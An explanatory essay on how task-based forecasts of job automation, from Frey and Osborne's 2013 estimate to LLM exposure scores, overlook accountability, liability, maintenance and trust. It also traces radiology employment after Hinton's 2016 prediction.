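# Why automation forecasts that count tasks overlook accountability, liability, maintenance and trust

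## How forecasters count tasks, and the four functions they tend to leave out

An automation forecast estimates how much paid work machines will take over, and sometimes when. Most forecasts of the past two decades use the task model, in which economic output comes from many separate tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever are cheaper. The model grew out of research on office computers. In 2003 the economist David Autor and two co-authors argued that computers take over routine tasks, which a worker can do by following explicit rules, and make people more productive at the rest.

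Counting tasks has a clear advantage over asking whether a machine can replace a whole worker, because it can describe a job that changes without disappearing. Word processors changed a secretary's work almost completely, yet firms kept employing secretaries. But the method can miss things a job supplies that nobody would list as tasks: someone who answers for the result, someone who pays if it does harm, someone who keeps it working next year, and a reason for strangers to rely on it. These omissions are only one possible reason for a failed forecast, since jobs also survive when the technology disappoints or when people buy more of what the job produces.

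### From a task list to a score

Forecasters usually take their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists tasks and rates skills and working conditions. One task of a gambling cage worker, for example, is to cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons. O\*NET groups this with an online merchant's task of confirming orders by e-mail, under the broader activity of carrying out sales and other financial transactions. Software can clearly confirm the orders, but the cage worker's task involves a person at a window handling cash, so a forecaster who rates broad activities will get a different answer from one who rates tasks. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 forecast, which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk, started from judgements about whole occupations, but most later forecasts start from tasks.

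*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scoring method that most later studies copy. It covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, labelled all the tasks, and human raters labelled the broader activities and a subset of the tasks. Both judged whether access to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for the work by at least half, at equal quality. A task had direct exposure if a chat window alone would achieve this, and went into a second class if it would take further software built on top of the model. All other tasks had no exposure. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same label about two times in three.

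The rubric counts output as equal in quality if the person who receives it would not notice or care that a language model had helped. A rater who took this literally would have to mark down any task whose recipient does care who did it, and the raters evidently found that hard to judge. Eloundou and colleagues list tasks for which a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy among the places where humans and GPT-4 tended to get stuck.

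An occupation's exposure score is the weighted share of its tasks that a given technology could do or speed up, according to some rubric. Direct exposure counts as one, exposure through further software as one half, and no exposure as zero. Tasks that O\*NET designates as core weigh twice as much as supplemental ones. If a job has ten tasks of equal weight, of which three have direct exposure, four need further software and three have no exposure, the sum is 3 + (4 × ½) = 5, and the job scores 50 percent.

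In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19 percent had at least half. These are still the most quoted numbers in the field, and they depend heavily on counting each task that needs additional software as half a task. When the researchers counted only what the language model could do by itself, 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed. When they counted the software-dependent tasks in full, the figure rose to as much as 49 percent.

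"GPTs are GPTs" does not predict when anyone will adopt language models, and it questions its own task list. It says it is unclear whether an occupation breaks down entirely into tasks, or whether the breakdown systematically omits things that competent work tacitly requires. If the breakdown misrepresents how people work, the paper says, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated." One of its results hints at this problem. When every task is weighted equally, barbers come out as fairly exposed, presumably because a barber's paperwork counts as much as the haircut.

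### The scores change with the rater

Three years later, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between them, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57 percent. Yin reported in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that, with GPT-4 included, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model. For economists, exposure was 10 percent with GPT-4, just over 50 percent with GPT-5 and 80 percent with Claude, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

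Some of the rise since GPT-4 could reflect real progress in AI, but that can hardly explain the gap among the three newer models, which came out within months of each other. The disagreement also affects findings about jobs. Yin and colleagues used the same statistical procedure to relate each model's scores to employment data. Depending on the model, the estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for US counties ranged from a significant loss of employment to an insignificant gain.

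Some forecasters have replaced ratings with records of what people use AI for. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found a similar weakness in these records. A platform's conversation logs reflect both what AI can do and who uses that platform. Swapping one platform's logs for another's changed the estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9, and logs from a single vendor's consumer and business channels gave effects of opposite sign.

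The 2023 ratings did predict fairly well where people would find language models useful, though. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares them with later use of the company's Claude models. Tasks with direct exposure, about one in seven of all tasks, account for 68 percent of observed use, while tasks with no exposure, roughly half of the list, account for 3 percent. Forecasting job losses requires much more than knowing where people will use the models.

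Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that the newer models disagreed most about supervisory roles and occupations that combine thinking with physical work. They take these to be the jobs in which judgement, trust and relationships matter most, which no rater can score from a sentence that leaves out the workplace. This is indirect evidence that the task list leaves something out. Raters may also disagree about supervisors because the descriptions are poor. Handel (2016), in *Stärken und Grenzen des O\*NET-Models*, judged the wording of many O\*NET items vague or overly complex, even though the ratings correlate sensibly with wages.

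Better raters would not remove all the instability, because part of it comes from how exposure is defined. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven openly available models and an up-to-date rubric that assumes an AI agent can browse the web and use office software. Most of the difference between their labels and the 2023 ones was in tasks that need software nobody has built yet. When those tasks had the old weight of one half, their index, adjusted to match observed use of Claude, counted fewer exposed workers than the benchmark, but with a weight of zero it counted more. They say no data can settle which weight to choose.

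### From a score to a forecast

An exposure score doesn't include a date or a number of jobs. Turning it into a forecast requires assuming that people will stop doing the exposed tasks, that firms will find the change worth paying for, that customers will keep buying about as much as before, and that nothing outside the task list keeps a person in the job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed the forecasting methods and found that most of them score what machines could automate in principle and neglect costs, incentives, the reorganisation of work and decisions that society makes. Of the methods reviewed, only expert surveys produced dates. Even a date can be ambiguous, because it may refer to when AI can do the work or to when AI is doing most of it, which may be much later.

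Researchers who build scores tend to be clear about what they don't measure. Mouchel and colleagues state that their score is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate. But Lund and colleagues followed the 2023 scores through a series of reports on the future of work and found that the reports often repeated the numbers without the caveats.

The best-known bridge from task scores to the whole economy is a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that he first circulated in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how small improvements add up. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, then:

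gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For the first factor, he started from the 2023 scores, estimated that about 20 percent of tasks were exposed, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of tasks. For the second, he used early experiments in which AI saved about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of the affected work, so the overall saving came to about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a decade. He lowered this to 0.53 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments.

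These figures are out of date, because their inputs describe the language models of 2022 and 2023. The published version keeps the formula, so the estimate is easy to rework. The formula simply multiplies its factors, so any error in the exposure share changes the result in proportion. Yin and colleagues found a 3.6-fold spread between raters, and an exposure share 3.6 times as large would raise the estimate from 0.66 percent to 2.4 percent. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the paper makes a broad claim but leaves out AI's effect on research. It argues that even a modest shift towards computing-heavy methods in science could double the rate of productivity growth, an effect that counting existing tasks would miss.

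The missing functions affect different parts of this formula. The experiments timed people who worked with AI and handed in the result as their own, so the 27 percent already includes some of the checking. A requirement that a licensed person approve the work, or an insurer's refusal to cover it, would instead affect the share of tasks that firms automate. But the 23 percent used for that share came from a study of what computer vision costs to build and run.

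### The four functions

An institutional function is something a role or product provides because of its standing with other people, beyond the output of its tasks. Four of them often come up when people explain why a job lasted longer than forecast.

Accountability means that an identified party must answer for a result and can face sanctions for it. A structural engineer who signs the drawings for a footbridge can lose her licence if the calculations were careless. A program may do the same calculations, perhaps better, but it cannot be sanctioned in this way because it holds no licence.

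Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a removal firm drops a piano, it owes the owner the piano's value, and its insurer usually pays.

Maintenance is the work that keeps a product or service reliable as its surroundings change. A spreadsheet that computes sales tax correctly in December will be wrong in January if the rate has gone up and nobody has updated the file.

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a result they cannot check, because the party responsible for it would lose something if it failed. A restaurant cannot test every oyster it serves, so it buys from a supplier who would lose the restaurant's business, and probably that of its neighbours, after one bad batch.

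Accountability, liability, maintenance and trust overlap but are distinct. Liability and accountability can occur separately, as when a company pays damages but no employee loses their job, or when a public official loses her job but pays no damages. The oyster supplier earns trust partly because it is liable. Maintenance differs from the other three because it is ordinary work that takes hours and that a machine might do. O\*NET records a good deal of it; one listed task of computer systems engineers is to monitor a system's operation for potential problems. But the list describes what people did before a new machine arrived, so it cannot include the maintenance that the machine will need.

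These functions do not necessarily protect the workers who now perform them. A firm that sells an AI service can accept liability, take out insurance and build a reputation. The function then moves to the firm, and the old job may disappear along with its tasks. Customers, courts and insurers will accept this more readily in some lines of work than in others, and their attitudes change. Eloundou and colleagues expected that a need for supervision would slow adoption at first, and that users would gradually learn when to rely on a model's output.

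### What the ratings record

O\*NET holds some information of this kind outside its task lists. Its *Work Context* file rates 894 occupations on 57 physical and social features of work. The most relevant is Consequence of Error, which Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context* defines as the effect of a worker's mistake that was not readily correctable. Other ratings cover how freely a worker decides without supervision and how often those decisions affect other people, money or an organisation's image. Two more, currently named Health and Safety of Other Workers and Work Outcomes and Results of Other Workers, cover responsibility for people at the same workplace. An occupation whose members work alone and answer to clients could therefore rate low on both. None of the ratings covers who pays for harm.

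Eloundou and colleagues used none of these ratings in their scores. They used O\*NET's data on skills and job preparation only afterwards, to see which kinds of jobs had scored high.

The clearest exception is an index from the International Monetary Fund. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, reasoned that society is less likely to hand work over completely when errors have grave consequences, as in flying an aircraft. They picked 11 of the 57 ratings, among them both responsibility ratings and Consequence of Error, and added a measure of how much training a job requires. These go into six components: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, criticality, routine and skills. The average of the six is a number θ between 0 and 1, which stands for the potential of AI to assist the worker instead of replacing them. The adjusted score is

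adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

where θ_min is the lowest value for any occupation, 0.31, which belongs to hand cutters and trimmers. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78, so their exposure shrinks to 53 percent of its original value. Lawyers and telemarketers start out about equally exposed, and the adjustment pulls them far apart.

This index is an attempt to count what the task list omits. The Statistics Canada study *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) applies it to census data and finds about 60 percent of employees in jobs highly exposed to AI, of whom roughly half (29 percent of all employees) are in jobs that AI may mainly assist. But accountability is a small part of the adjustment. Responsibility is one of six components, so moving an occupation from the bottom of that scale to the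 top takes at most 17 percentage points off the multiplier, the same as moving it from indoor, solitary work to outdoor work in close contact with others. The authors acknowledge that they chose the ratings by judgement. They also expect the adjustment to matter less as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, even in jobs with heavy responsibility.

Mouchel and colleagues gave their seven models six work-context ratings along with each task, including one for responsibility for others' health and safety, but told the models not to let the ratings override the activity described. The added context, which also included news and research passages, mostly shifted the overall level of the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. This may mean that functions such as accountability matter less than people suppose, or that a rating for a whole occupation doesn't show which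 of its tasks need a signature.

### Hours left over, and a test for failed forecasts

Suppose a 40-hour job consists of ten four-hour tasks, and AI takes over eight of them. A forecaster who counts tasks concludes that 8 hours of work remain. But if someone must check each of the eight outputs, and each check takes one hour, a quarter of the time the task used to take, then 16 hours remain. The saving drops from 80 percent to 60 percent, and output per worker rises 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

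If *s* is the share of tasks that AI takes over and *c* is the time for a check as a fraction of the old task time, the share of the job that remains is (1 − *s*) + *s* × *c*. The second term grows as automation spreads. If AI took over all ten tasks, a task count would put the remaining work at zero, but the checks would still take 10 hours. Checking is only one way that an omitted function can take up a worker's time. A signature may take only a minute, but if a rule requires the signer to be on the premises, the employer pays for the whole day.

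The same job shows why it is misleading to read an exposure score as a list of vanished tasks. Under the 2023 rubric, "exposed" means only that a tool cuts the time a task takes by at least half. If a tool exactly halved the time for the eight exposed tasks, each would still take two hours, and the whole job would take 24 hours, not counting any added checks.

Employment depends on both the hours each unit of output requires and the number of units customers buy. In the example with checking, employment would stay level if demand grew 2.5-fold. A forecast of job losses can therefore be wrong for three reasons, each of which leaves different evidence.

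- **Weaker technology.** The machine does fewer of the tasks than the forecaster thought, or does them badly. Tests of the machine on the actual work should show this, and the jobs should begin to go once it improves.
- **Growing demand.** The machine does the tasks and each unit takes fewer hours, but customers buy so many more units that employment holds up. Figures for output and for output per worker should show this.
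- **An uncounted function.** The machine does the tasks well, and still people spend hours on checking, signing or repairs, or a law, a contract, an insurer or a wary customer insists on a person. Adoption should then move when the requirement changes, even if the machine stays the same.

Most real cases will involve more than one of these causes. Suppose 100 people do the job above and a forecast predicts that 20 of them will remain. AI then takes over five tasks instead of eight, which leaves work for 50 people. Checks on those five tasks add an hour each and raise the number to 62.5. Demand grows by a fifth, and 75 people keep their jobs. Of the 55 jobs the forecast missed, 30 remain because AI took over fewer tasks than predicted, 12.5 because of checking and 12.5 because of demand. (Adding the causes in another order would change the split somewhat.) Someone who knew only that 75 jobs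 survived could credit them all to whichever cause they preferred.

Weak technology and an uncounted function are the hardest obstacles to tell apart, since people often check a machine because it makes mistakes. It helps to ask whether the check would continue if the machine made no more mistakes than the person it replaced. If the check would stop, the obstacle was technical. If a court, a regulator or a customer would still want a person to answer for the result, the forecaster left out a function. The most direct test is to compare places that have the same machine but different rules, where such places exist.

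Forecasts that count tasks are sometimes right. Some jobs disappear along with their tasks, because the worker's role in accountability, liability, maintenance or trust moved to a company or turned out not to be needed. These cases are evidence against the idea that such roles protect a job.

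## The 2013 forecast that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more accounted for 47 percent of US employment, and those below 0.3 accounted for 33 percent. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted more than 4,100 academic citations of the paper by August 2019 and listed studies that applied the same occupation scores to Britain, Germany, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries.

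### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand, with a 1 for automatable and a 0 for not. They did this with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They worked by "eyeballing" the tasks and job descriptions in O\*NET, asking whether each job's tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. A job got a 1 only if they thought a machine could do all of its tasks, sometimes after someone had simplified them. They labelled only the jobs they felt most confident about. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, paralegals, loan officers and taxi drivers, and a 0 to the other 33, including surgeons, judges, plumbers and waiters.

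To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they needed measurable features. They argued that three engineering bottlenecks would hold computers back for a decade or two, and chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent them:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
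- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

O\*NET offered 246 such ratings at the time. Coelli and Borland found no detailed justification for choosing these nine over plausible alternatives, such as complex problem-solving as a sign of creative work.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gives every occupation a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

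probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a 50 percent probability of automation, 0.85 gives 70 percent, and 2.75 gives 94 percent. The model is more flexible than an ordinary regression because it can represent cases where one rating matters only when another is high.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not automatable, the classifier gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89 percent of the time. But this only shows that it could reproduce the researchers' opinions, since there were no outcomes yet to compare its predictions with.

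The researchers then trained the classifier on all 70 occupations they had labelled and applied it to the full 702, including those 70, so that it could correct labels that looked like mistakes. Some corrections were odd. The researchers had judged waiters and waitresses not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of being automatable.

The last step was to add up the jobs in the high-risk occupations. All 702 occupations together employed about 138 million people in 2010, so 47 percent comes to roughly 65 million. The total depends heavily on the threshold for high risk. Coelli and Borland redid the sum for employees only and got 64 percent with a threshold of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7 and 31 percent with 0.9.

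A probability of 94 percent is the model's estimate of how likely an occupation is to belong with those the researchers considered fully automatable, not the chance that the job will disappear by some date.

### What Frey and Osborne claimed

Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 paper that they were estimating what computers could potentially replace "from a technological capabilities point of view", and that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". This answers the common criticism that the jobs are still there. They listed several factors they had left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation, political resistance and public acceptance, but not liability for a machine's mistakes. On regulation, they noted that California and Nevada were changing their laws to allow driverless cars and that other states would have to do the same.

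Other passages in "The Future of Employment" make stronger claims. In the introduction, Frey and Osborne write that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". Later they suggest reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with computers likely to replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and in the conclusion they write "perhaps over the next decade or two". Because most occupations scored either very high or very low, they also saw two waves of automation in the results, with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think this pattern is much more likely to be a by-product of the method, which fitted a curve of this type to labels split almost evenly between 1 and 0.

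Many readers took the result as a forecast of job losses. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a 2022 article, described it as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years. Frey and Osborne revisited the paper in 2023 and, according to Fortune (2023), asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

Given the paper's claims, a fairer test is whether occupations with high scores have done worse than those with low scores, rather than whether 47 percent of jobs have disappeared.

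### No rating for responsibility

None of the nine ratings measures who is accountable for the work. Frey and Osborne took one of them, cramped work space, from the same O\*NET file that contains Consequence of Error and the two responsibility ratings, but they did not use those three. They expect computers to advise people in critical settings such as intensive care, and write that elsewhere "algorithms will themselves be responsible for appropriate decision-making". They seem to mean that the algorithm will make the decision, not that it will be accountable for the result.

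The omission often makes no difference to the score. Physicians, lawyers, judges and civil engineers carry heavy responsibility, but the researchers labelled their jobs not automatable anyway. The omission matters more for jobs that combine responsibility with little need for originality or persuasion. Nuclear reactor operators, who need a federal licence, scored 95 percent, and school bus drivers scored 89 percent.

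The forecast gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation. The researchers had labeled the occupation 1, meaning fully automatable, so the figure largely repeats their own label. Coelli and Borland reprint the 17 tasks that O\*NET listed for it, which include interviewing employees, inspecting cash, checking inventory against the ledger and designing accounting systems. They find it hard to see how anyone who had read the list could call the job fully automatable. The list also includes preparing reports on audit findings, but not signing an audit opinion or taking responsibility for it afterwards.

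An audit opinion is a letter in which an independent accounting firm states whether a company's accounts give a fair picture under the accounting rules. Suppose a furniture maker asks a bank for a loan, and its accounts list $3 million worth of timber in a warehouse. The company has a reason to exaggerate, and the bank cannot easily check whether the timber exists. The auditor visits the warehouse, counts some of the stock and signs the letter. The bank can rely on the letter partly because the auditor has a lot to lose by signing carelessly. The client may sue, and in some circumstances so may the lender. State boards can take away an accountant's licence, and other clients may leave. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron failed.

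Regulators also depend on the auditor's signature. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file annual accounts that an independent, registered firm has audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission could not check thousands of companies itself, so it relies on firms that it and a specialised oversight board can inspect, fine or bar.

The question used to label jobs as automatable assumed that the necessary data were available, which left out most of the difficulty of getting reliable information. An auditor, for example, has to find out whether a company's data are true. Coelli and Borland make a similar point about other jobs. Frey and Osborne labelled 13 professional and technical occupations automatable, and in 12 of them "getting information" is at least as important as in the average job.

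Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks work with the same ledgers as accountants and auditors but don't sign opinions. The classifier put their risk of automation at 98 percent. In federal employment counts, accountants and auditors grew from roughly 1.3 million jobs in 2012 to 1.6 million in 2024, while the clerks declined from about 1.8 million to about 1.6 million. Federal projections for the following decade show accountant and auditor jobs growing by about 5 percent and clerk jobs shrinking by a similar percentage.

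This is what one would expect if the signature protected accountants, but most accountants never sign an audit opinion. They prepare taxes, draw up budgets or work inside a company, and in an audit one partner signs for the whole team. Other explanations are that clerks do more routine work, which older software already handled well, and that accountants' work has changed. Sampson's *Predicting Job Automation* describes a case study of a firm that retrained accountants to build the software that would take over the routine parts of their jobs, because building it required an accountant's expertise. A more direct test would be to count auditors before and after a country changes its audit rules. Britain, for instance, has repeatedly raised the size below which a company needs no audit.

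### How the scores compare with what happened

Coelli and Borland ran the most careful test of the scores against employment. They measured employment growth in 701 of the occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the others, but the difference was statistically weak. The full range of probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk category did. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0.

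They then added a classification based on Autor's older distinction between routine and non-routine work, which also separates cognitive from manual jobs. The effect of the Frey and Osborne score then shrank to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Routine cognitive occupations, mostly office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. The scores mostly reproduced this division, since 81 percent of routine cognitive employment was in the high-risk class, compared with 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment. They were informative but added very little to the older method. Both methods left most of the variation in growth unexplained, with the classification accounting for about 8 percent.

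The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours automation, made a simpler comparison of risk scores and job losses, using data to the end of 2021. *Oops*, ITIF's post on the results, reports a correlation of 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in job loss. Employment of insurance underwriters, whose risk Frey and Osborne had put at 99 percent, rose by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, the occupation with the lowest risk, fell by 8.9 percent. The correlation is better evidence than these two examples because it covers all the occupations. The post also overstates the 2013 study's claim, describing it as a prediction that 47 percent of jobs would likely be eliminated.

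*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) examined changes in automation separately from changes in employment, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 US jobs were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in automation. The 25 most predictive job features in O\*NET explained about 55 percent, and the strongest was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment.

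In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged that the experts' standards might have drifted, in which case automation could have increased a lot without appearing in the reports. In May 2025 he added a note to a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying that his co-author had told him five more years of data did not change the results much.

Sampson tested the 2013 scores on 397 occupations, using O\*NET surveys that ask workers how automated their job is. The scores explained none of the change between the 2011 and 2023 editions. They explained about 10 percent of the differences in how automated jobs were in 2023, while the 2011 level alone explained 46 percent. But among jobs that were equally automated in 2011, those with higher scores were somewhat more automated in 2023.

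This measure has problems. Workers reported slightly less automation in 2023 than in 2011, which is hard to believe. Sampson suggests that people may have stopped thinking of things like word processors as automation. Or the most automated jobs may have disappeared, leaving no workers to survey. If so, the data would omit the cases in which the forecast was most accurate.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had cited as vulnerable. Together they grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6 percent for all jobs. Telemarketing, which the 2013 forecast gave a 99 percent probability of automation, lost half its jobs in that decade. But it had already lost more than a third of its jobs in the decade before, so the decline began well before modern AI. Jobs for loan officers, rated at 98 percent, fell by 3.5 percent,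 while jobs for paralegals, rated at 94 percent, grew by almost 14 percent.

The most recent test, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), uses data from 2019 to 2024. It found that employment fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk and 6 percent in those they had rated moderate-risk, while low-risk occupations did better than both. The high-risk average counts each occupation equally, regardless of size. Employment of fashion models, which the 2013 classifier had put at 98 percent risk, grew by 131 percent, and without them the group's average would be a decline of about 6 percent. The study covers only 70 occupations, drawn from lists of jobs with the most and the least potential for help from AI, and the period includes the pandemic. Like the earlier tests, it supports a loose connection between the scores and job losses.

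### How much the missing functions explain

Most of the error seems to come from the labels. Frey and Osborne's labels were meant to reflect what the equipment of 2013 could do, but no equipment of that time could drive a taxi through a city or do all the work of a fast-food cook. In the years Coelli and Borland studied, employers mostly had no machine that could take over these jobs completely, even if someone had been willing to answer for its mistakes.

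There is also evidence that the scores themselves are flawed. Frey and Osborne argued that dexterity protects jobs, but in their results the high-risk occupations required more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones, with an average rating of 36 compared with 22. Coelli and Borland got similar results when they replaced the classifier with simpler models, so they suspect the labels. The researchers who labelled the training data had marked sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and dishwashers as automatable, so the classifier associated manual work with risk. Actual employment followed the opposite pattern, at least at the bottom of the scale, where the occupations that needed the least perception and manipulation grew more slowly than those in the middle.

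Judging whole occupations may have added to the error, since people with the same job title do different things. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2017) estimated risk from what individual workers reported doing and concluded that only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland, however, attribute most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent to the later study's coarser data, which grouped workers into 39 occupations.

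Demand also helps explain why some jobs rated at high risk grew. Personal care aides had a 74 percent probability of automation in the forecast, but their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. No robot could do their work, and an ageing population needed more of them.

None of these tests measures the effect of accountability, liability, maintenance or trust. Coelli and Borland did not include the ratings for responsibility and Consequence of Error in their regressions, so their results don't show whether occupations with more responsibility did better than their scores implied. The routine classification has no measure of accountability either, yet it predicted employment better than the 2013 scores did. So a forecaster who counted tasks could have done noticeably better by using better information about the tasks, without considering who is accountable for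 the work.

It is still unclear whether the legal requirement for a signature protected auditors' jobs. Accounting jobs grew over those years, but this is weak evidence that it did, because no software could carry out a whole audit and firms would have needed people even without the requirement.

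## Radiologists after the 2016 prediction

Frey and Osborne had labelled physicians not automatable. Three years later, in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that within five years neural networks would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images, though The New Republic quotes him adding, "It might be 10 years."

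Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates the prediction in this statement from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether a machine could read scans, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans other doctors order and who may sign a report. Hinton drew his conclusion about jobs from his forecast of when machines would be able to read scans.

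Hinton later wrote in an e-mail that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most image interpretation within a few years. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he estimated that his timing was off by about a factor of three, which would move the five-year forecast to about 2031.

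### More radiologists, and still a shortage

The number of radiologists enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, rose 17.3 percent from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate of about 10 percent growth over the past ten years. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts it at $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so on those figures pay rose about a tenth in real terms.

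Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The total is about one vacancy for every five radiologists in the Medicare count, though it may include duplicates.

Hospitals did not take Hinton's advice about training. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026), US programmes in diagnostic radiology offered 1,129 posts to new trainees in 2022 and filled all but one. In 2026 they offered 1,239 and filled 98 percent. With interventional radiology and other branches, the 2026 total was 1,478, a record according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). But the pool of applicants for diagnostic radiology has shrunk by 15.5 percent since 2023, according to APDR, the association of US radiology programme directors. Some radiologists worry that talk of AI puts students off.

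If programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, the last trainees would have finished around 2021, because training takes about five years. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. At the later rate, five years without newcomers would have cut the workforce by about 12 percent by 2026. These departures also help explain the shortage, since the number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists. The ACR expects the gap to stay much the same until 2055, with the number of radiologists and the volume of imaging both growing by around a fifth.

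### How well the software reads

In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa argues that such benchmark results showed little about hospital work. Most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of scan, so a program that finds lung nodules on a chest CT will not report a broken rib. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of US imaging. To cover an ordinary day's work, a radiologist would have to run dozens of programs and combine their answers.

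A tool can also be as much as 20 percentage points less accurate on scans from hospitals outside its training data, partly because hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently. A drop of that size would turn a model that is right nine times in ten into one that is right seven times in ten. Developers often don't check for this problem. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A hospital that buys a tool therefore takes on the new work of checking it on its own patients first.

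Computer-aided mammography shows that a promising tool can stay in use for years without helping. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after trials in which radiologists using the software outperformed radiologists alone. From 2001 Medicare paid an extra $7 for each screening mammogram read with it, and by 2010 both the software and a clinician read about 74 percent of US mammograms. One study covered 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers. A review of other studies found that a second human reader did better than the software, catching more cancers and slightly reducing the number of women called back. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

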